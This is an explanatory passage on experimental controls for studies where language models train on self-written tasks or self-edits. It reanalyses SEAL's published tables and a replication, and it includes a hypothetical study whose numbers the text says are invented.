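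All the training results come from Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues measured the noise of one other model, gpt-oss-20b, but didn't train it. Training lasted about 270 weight updates, far fewer than in the work that claims new abilities, and the central comparison rests on 22 hard problems. The training problems were also much easier than AIME, so a model that learns only from problems it can already solve had little chance of learning to solve the hardest ones. The team says its result doesn't cover methods in which a model writes its own problems to get past this limit.

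*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) studies such a method. A 4B model wrote its own tasks, and a program that runs code supplied the answers. The researchers trained three copies separately and tested them on 889 items, none of which the base model had answered correctly:

| Copy | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 60 | 67 |
| 2 | 31 | 63 | 83 |
| 3 | 34 | 49 | 59 |

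If the researchers chose the items because the base model had failed them, an untrained copy would probably solve a few on a second try, as in the frozen control. That would inflate the first generation's score but not the rise afterwards. The later gains, though, were less one-sided. Across the three copies, the third generation solved 103 items that the second had missed and missed 66 that the second had solved. The researchers also warn that combining the copies' results can't distinguish one model that keeps improving from several that each improve once at different times. To tell these apart, they started four fresh runs and planned to judge each on its own, but the first attempt hit a storage limit before any run finished.

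## Controls for a model that writes its own weight updates

A model can write its own weight updates as well as its own tasks. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests this with a method called SEAL. SEAL needs extra controls because the model trains in two ways, and either can raise the score. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write better self-edits, and the model then updates its weights on the self-edit it has written.

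### How SEAL works

In the main experiment, the model has to learn the facts in a passage so that it can later answer questions about them without the text.

1. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of the passage's implications.
2. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit together with the passage.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The share it gets right is the self-edit's reward.
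4. The original model trains on the self-edits with the highest rewards, so that it writes more like them.

If θ stands for the model's weights, then

θ′ = θ after fine-tuning on the self-edit, and reward = accuracy of θ′ on the questions.

The reward depends on the model's parameters, θ, as well as on the self-edit, so a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help a later one. The team therefore had the current model write new self-edits in each round and scored them on that model.

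The team first tried GRPO and PPO but found the training unstable, so they switched to a simpler method that resembles STaR. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The team tested every self-edit three times, kept the best one for each passage, and fine-tuned the model on those 50.

The passages, questions and correct answers came from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, so the loop uses outside information while the model learns to write self-edits. The final test uses 200 other passages with 974 questions, and the model writes self-edits without seeing the questions.

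### What each comparison isolates

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B. The team tested it in two ways, once with a separate copy trained on each passage and once with a single copy trained on all 200. These are the scores from the first version of the paper:

| Text the copy trained on | One passage per copy | 200 passages in one copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
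| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and implications written after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's headline gain of 13.5 points is over training on the passage alone. That is a weak baseline, because one passage usually states each fact once. Candès and Hashimoto write that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. Any method that restates the passage should therefore beat this baseline.

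The untrained model's own implications account for 6.2 of the 13.5 points, and learning to write better ones accounts for the other 7.3. When a single copy of the model was trained on 200 passages, learning to write better implications added only 2.8 of 11.6 points.

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the one-passage test is 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions. The standard error of a single score on this test is about 1.6 points, so the two are tied. Matching a much larger model is still a good result, though GPT-4.1 had no training for this task. The 4.4-point lead in the 200-passage test is less secure because SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a second-hand summary, reverses the order, giving 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data.

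### A better instruction or better writing

The team also tried other instructions for writing the self-edit, with the same test and one passage per copy:

| Instruction | Untrained model | After two rounds of SEAL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the implications | 39.7% | 47.0% | 7.3 points |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% | 2.5 points |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% | 7.1 points |
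| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.6% | 6.2 points |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% | 11.4 points |

With a one-sentence instruction to rewrite the passage, the untrained model scored 49.4%. That is higher than SEAL's headline score of 47.0%, which took two rounds of reinforcement learning on the original prompt, and the 46.3% from GPT-4.1's data. Training with the better instruction raised the score to 55.6%, so 6.2 points is a fairer estimate of what training adds than 13.5. *Self-Adapting Language Models* reports a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but the long-list prompt gained only 2.5, or 3.1 at its best after one round.

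Length may explain part of these gains. In the published example, the self-edits grew longer over the rounds. The one-passage test trains on each line of the self-edit as a separate text, one at a time, for ten passes, so a 20-line self-edit produces about 200 weight updates and a 10-line one about 100. If the reward favours longer self-edits, SEAL may partly be learning to train for longer. Length can't be the full explanation, because the very long list did worse than the long one before SEAL was trained.

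Two controls would separate length from quality. The experimenters could give every arm the same number of weight updates, or add an arm that always keeps the longest of the five self-edits and ignores the questions. The second control is equivalent to rewarding format alone.

### Shuffled and swapped self-edits

The SEAL experiments include no self-edits with the wrong content. A control of this kind would train a copy of the model on the self-edit for one passage, then ask it about another. If the gain comes only from the facts in the self-edit, the copy should score about 32.7%, the same as the model without the update. A higher score would mean that some of the gain comes from training on any text of this kind, perhaps because it teaches the model to answer briefly.

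Training on irrelevant text can also harm the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists a result from SEAL's published data in which the model received the passage with no instruction and scored 13.8% after training on what it wrote. The paper's figures imply that the model scored about 32% before the update, so a bad self-edit can lower the score by about 18 points. A low score with shuffled self-edits could therefore mean either that the right content is essential or that the wrong content harms the model.

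Another control shuffles the rewards but leaves each self-edit paired with its own passage. The experimenters then keep one of the five self-edits at random instead of the best one. This measures how much the model gains from fine-tuning on its own self-edits when the rewards carry no information about which are better.

It is also unclear which of the model's two roles improved. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the self-edit, and that same model then trains on it. The gain could come from better writing or from a model that learns more easily from such text. The published scores fill two of the four cells needed to tell:

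| | Untrained model trains on the self-edit | SEAL-trained model trains on the self-edit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model writes it | 39.7% | not tested |
| SEAL-trained model writes it | not tested | 47.0% |

"Self-Adapting Language Models" notes that one model could write self-edits for another, but it reports no experiment that tries this. If the base model scored 47.0% after training on the SEAL-trained model's self-edits, all of the 7.3-point gain would come from writing better self-edits. The SEAL-trained model should also be tested without any self-edit. Its training passages shared some topics with the test passages, though no passages were the same, so it may have picked up a few useful facts.

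Another problem with SQuAD is that the model already knew some of the material. Before training on a self-edit, it answered about a third of the questions without the passage. The training may bring back facts that it half remembered from Wikipedia. Testing on documents newer than the model's training data, or on passages about invented people and places, would control for this.

### Eight puzzles chosen for being solvable

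SEAL's other test uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with no special training on these puzzles. Here the self-edit is a list of settings that specifies which of four kinds of extra examples to generate (such as rotated or resized copies), what learning rate to use, how long to train, and whether to train on all the text or only on the output grids.

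The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 puzzles and was then trained on the self-edits that had led to a correct answer. The team tested it on eight other puzzles, with five self-edits each.

| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no weight update | 0% |
| Self-edits from the untrained model | 20% (8 of 40) |
| Self-edits after SEAL training | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
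| One fixed set of settings written by experts | 100% |

The team picked the eight test puzzles from the full evaluation set because the model could solve them with the best settings. That explains the 100% score, and it means the 72.5% score doesn't measure how the model would do on ARC as a whole. The filter doesn't obviously explain the gap between 20% and 72.5%, since both arms faced the same puzzles. But with only eight puzzles, a single one can move the score by 12.5 points.

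One fixed set of settings solved all eight puzzles, so none of them needed its own. SEAL may just have learned a good default from the 11 practice puzzles. The SEAL paper makes a related point in defending its small training set, noting that learning a fixed self-edit doesn't take many examples.

Giving each puzzle the settings that the model wrote for a different puzzle would test whether the model adapts to individual puzzles. If the success rate stayed near 72.5%, the model would not be adapting, and the fair comparison would be an ordinary search for the best settings on the 11 practice puzzles. The untrained 1B model's guesses at a learning rate are a much weaker baseline.

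### Grading and forgetting

GPT-4.1 marked the answers in the passage test. It was given the correct answers, which makes marking much easier than judging quality. The marking instructions allow extra information as long as the response conveys the correct answer and doesn't contradict it. A model that recites several facts from the passage could therefore get credit for a question it hasn't really answered. Hand-marking a sample of answers from each arm would show whether this matters.

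The one-passage test can't detect forgetting, since each self-edit changes a separate copy of the model. The team checked for forgetting by applying eight self-edits in sequence to one model and retesting it on all the earlier passages after each. Scores on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. The standard errors were mostly between two and four points, so small losses would be hard to detect.

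That experiment covers only facts the model had recently learned, so it would not detect an update that harmed the model's arithmetic. Asking a fixed set of unrelated questions before the first self-edit and after each one would measure any wider damage.

### A partial replication

Cheong and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with changes. They used Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and left the original passage out of the training text, because they wanted any gain to come from the self-edit. They also added two arms in which the model wrote its own instruction for making self-edits. In one of these it could see a record of earlier instructions and their scores. These are the scores on SEAL's 200 test passages:

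| Rounds of training | List implications | Rewrite the passage | Own instruction | Own instruction, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The rewriting instruction again scored highest before training, but its score then fell by 9.6 points over four rounds of training, whereas in the original experiment it had risen by 6.2 over two. Cheong and colleagues found that the rewrites became shorter as training went on and suspect that the model was learning to drop facts. The score for listing implications rose by 7.1 points, almost the same as SEAL's 7.3, though from a much lower start.

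The biggest rise in the table, from 4.4% to 45.1%, is mostly recovery from a bad start. The model's first instruction came with a learning rate so high that it badly damaged the updated copy. The record also started with SEAL's two best and two worst instructions and their scores, and the model ended up combining the two best. Even with this much outside help, that arm didn't reach the 50.3% that the untrained model scored with the rewriting instruction.

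Cheong and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference from SEAL. They changed the model, the text it trained on and the grader (Claude Haiku 4.5), and they kept the best two self-edits per passage instead of one. They also reused settings that the SEAL team had tuned for Qwen2.5. With so many changes at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered. The 95% intervals of about three points measure variation between passages, not between training runs.

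Their main results also lack the simplest control, the score of Qwen3-8B with no update. If Qwen3-8B could already answer 30% of the questions, as Qwen2.5-7B could, then training on its lists of implications lowered its score in every round.

### A study with all the controls

The example below combines these controls with those from the earlier sections. None of its numbers come from a real experiment.

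Suppose a new method has a model write practice problems with solutions and train on them. As in SEAL, the model's score on some checked problems determines which sets of practice problems it learns to write. The developers report that the model's score on a public mathematics test rose from 40% to 60%. They trained five times and published the best run.

A second group tests the method on models from two families, called A and B here. They use 400 problems written after both models' training data ended and train each arm five times, stopping at a point they fixed in advance. They search for the best prompt for every arm on a separate set of problems. The arms are:

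- **Tuned baseline:** the untrained model with its best prompt.
- **Frozen control:** the same untrained model, put through the whole evaluation again.
- **Random rewards:** the same training, except that coin flips decide which practice sets the model learns from.
- **The method:** the training as its developers described it.
- **Outside teacher:** a stronger model writes the same amount of practice material.

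| Arm (average of five runs where the model trains) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| Frozen control | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Random rewards | 45.0% | 29.0% |
| The method | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Outside teacher | 56.0% | 45.0% |

For model A, the 20-point gain shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer:

| Comparison for model A | Before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
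| Public test, developers' prompt, best run | 40 → 60 | 20 points |
| Public test, developers' prompt, average run | 40 → 57 | 17 points |
| New problems, developers' prompt, average run | 33 → 47 | 14 points |
| New problems, best prompt for each model | 42 → 48 | 6 points |
| New problems, best prompts, against random rewards | 45 → 48 | 3 points |

Choosing the best run accounts for three points of the gain. Another three disappear on new problems, probably because the model recalled the public test. Giving the untrained model a good prompt removes eight points, the largest cut. These amounts depend on the order of the controls because the confounds overlap. If the group had tuned the prompts before changing the problems, the prompt might have accounted for more than eight points and recall for fewer than three.

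Each difference between arms answers a separate question:

| Difference | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen control − tuned baseline | How much does the score move with no training? | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Method − tuned baseline | Does the training beat a good prompt? | +6 | +2 |
| Random rewards − tuned baseline | What does the procedure do when the reward carries no information? | +3 | −2 |
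| Method − random rewards | Does the information in the reward matter? | +3 | +4 |
| Outside teacher − tuned baseline | Could this set-up have shown a large gain? | +14 | +14 |

The frozen control shows that measurement noise is small here, but noise matters more when the group counts individual problems gained and lost. The teacher's gain on model B shows that B can learn under these settings, so a broken set-up didn't cause the method's small gain there. To claim new ability, the group would also need to draw hundreds of samples per problem from the base model and use the pooled-baseline test described earlier to decide which problems had really changed.

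Variation between training runs adds uncertainty. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two trained arms has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the method's lead over random rewards on model A is then about −1.4 to +7.4 points. The group would need about 16 runs of each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference. The method's six-point lead over the tuned baseline is better supported, with an interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. On model B, the two-point lead could be due to chance.

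### Random rewards are an active treatment

A control arm with random rewards still changes the model's weights, often thousands of times, so its effect can't be subtracted as simply as that of a placebo, which contains no drug. Under GRPO, clipping pushes the model towards outputs it already tends to produce, and in a SEAL-style loop the model trains on a random selection of its own writing.

Subtracting the random arm's gain can understate what the method taught. On 400 problems, model A gets 24 more correct answers with the method and 12 more with random rewards. Suppose the method taught a step that all 24 problems require, while random rewards made the model write longer answers, which solved 12 of the same problems. The method would then have taught the model to solve 24 problems, but subtracting would leave only 12.

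Subtracting the random arm's score can also remove too little. In model B, random rewards lowered the score by two points, so the method leads the random arm by four points even though it gained only two over the untrained model. The other two points are damage that the method avoided. Random rewards also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score in a real experiment, the random-token study by Mao and colleagues.

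The amount of training can also differ, because coin-flip rewards under GRPO keep changing the weights on questions that the model already answers correctly every time.

A cautious reader would compare the method with the tuned baseline or the random arm, whichever scores higher. The difference is then three points for model A and two for model B. Papers should report both arms' scores next to the method's, since the subtracted figure alone doesn't show whether the random arm helped or harmed.

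### Cheap and costly controls

Some of these controls cost almost nothing. Xu and colleagues list what each one added to the cost of their audit of self-training. Recording how often answers hit the length cap was free, and so was reusing every arm's starting evaluation as another measurement of the untrained model. Enlarging the refusal test cost $2, measuring the untrained model's noise properly cost $27, and calculating in advance how many problems the study needed cost $88. Repeating the training with at least three seeds cost $282, more than all the others together.

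One round of SEAL's training takes about six hours on two H100s, which are high-end Nvidia processors, and nearly all of that time is spent updating and testing 750 copies of the model. The shuffled-passage control needs no new updates if the experimenters keep the 200 updated copies from the final test, because it only requires asking each copy about a different passage. Swapping the writer and the learner takes 200 new updates for each missing cell, or about an hour and a half at the same speed.

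Selecting self-edits at random in SEAL takes little compute because it skips scoring the candidates. A random-reward arm under GRPO takes about as much compute as the method itself, since the model still samples all the answers and makes all the updates.

Repeated runs on several model families take the most computing time. Five seeds on two families would take ten full runs of SEAL's two rounds, or 120 hours on the same two processors before any testing. New problems need little computing time, but people have to write them and check the answers.

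It makes sense to run the controls that take the least compute first, because they can make the others unnecessary. In SEAL's case, trying one more instruction on the untrained model was enough to match the headline score.
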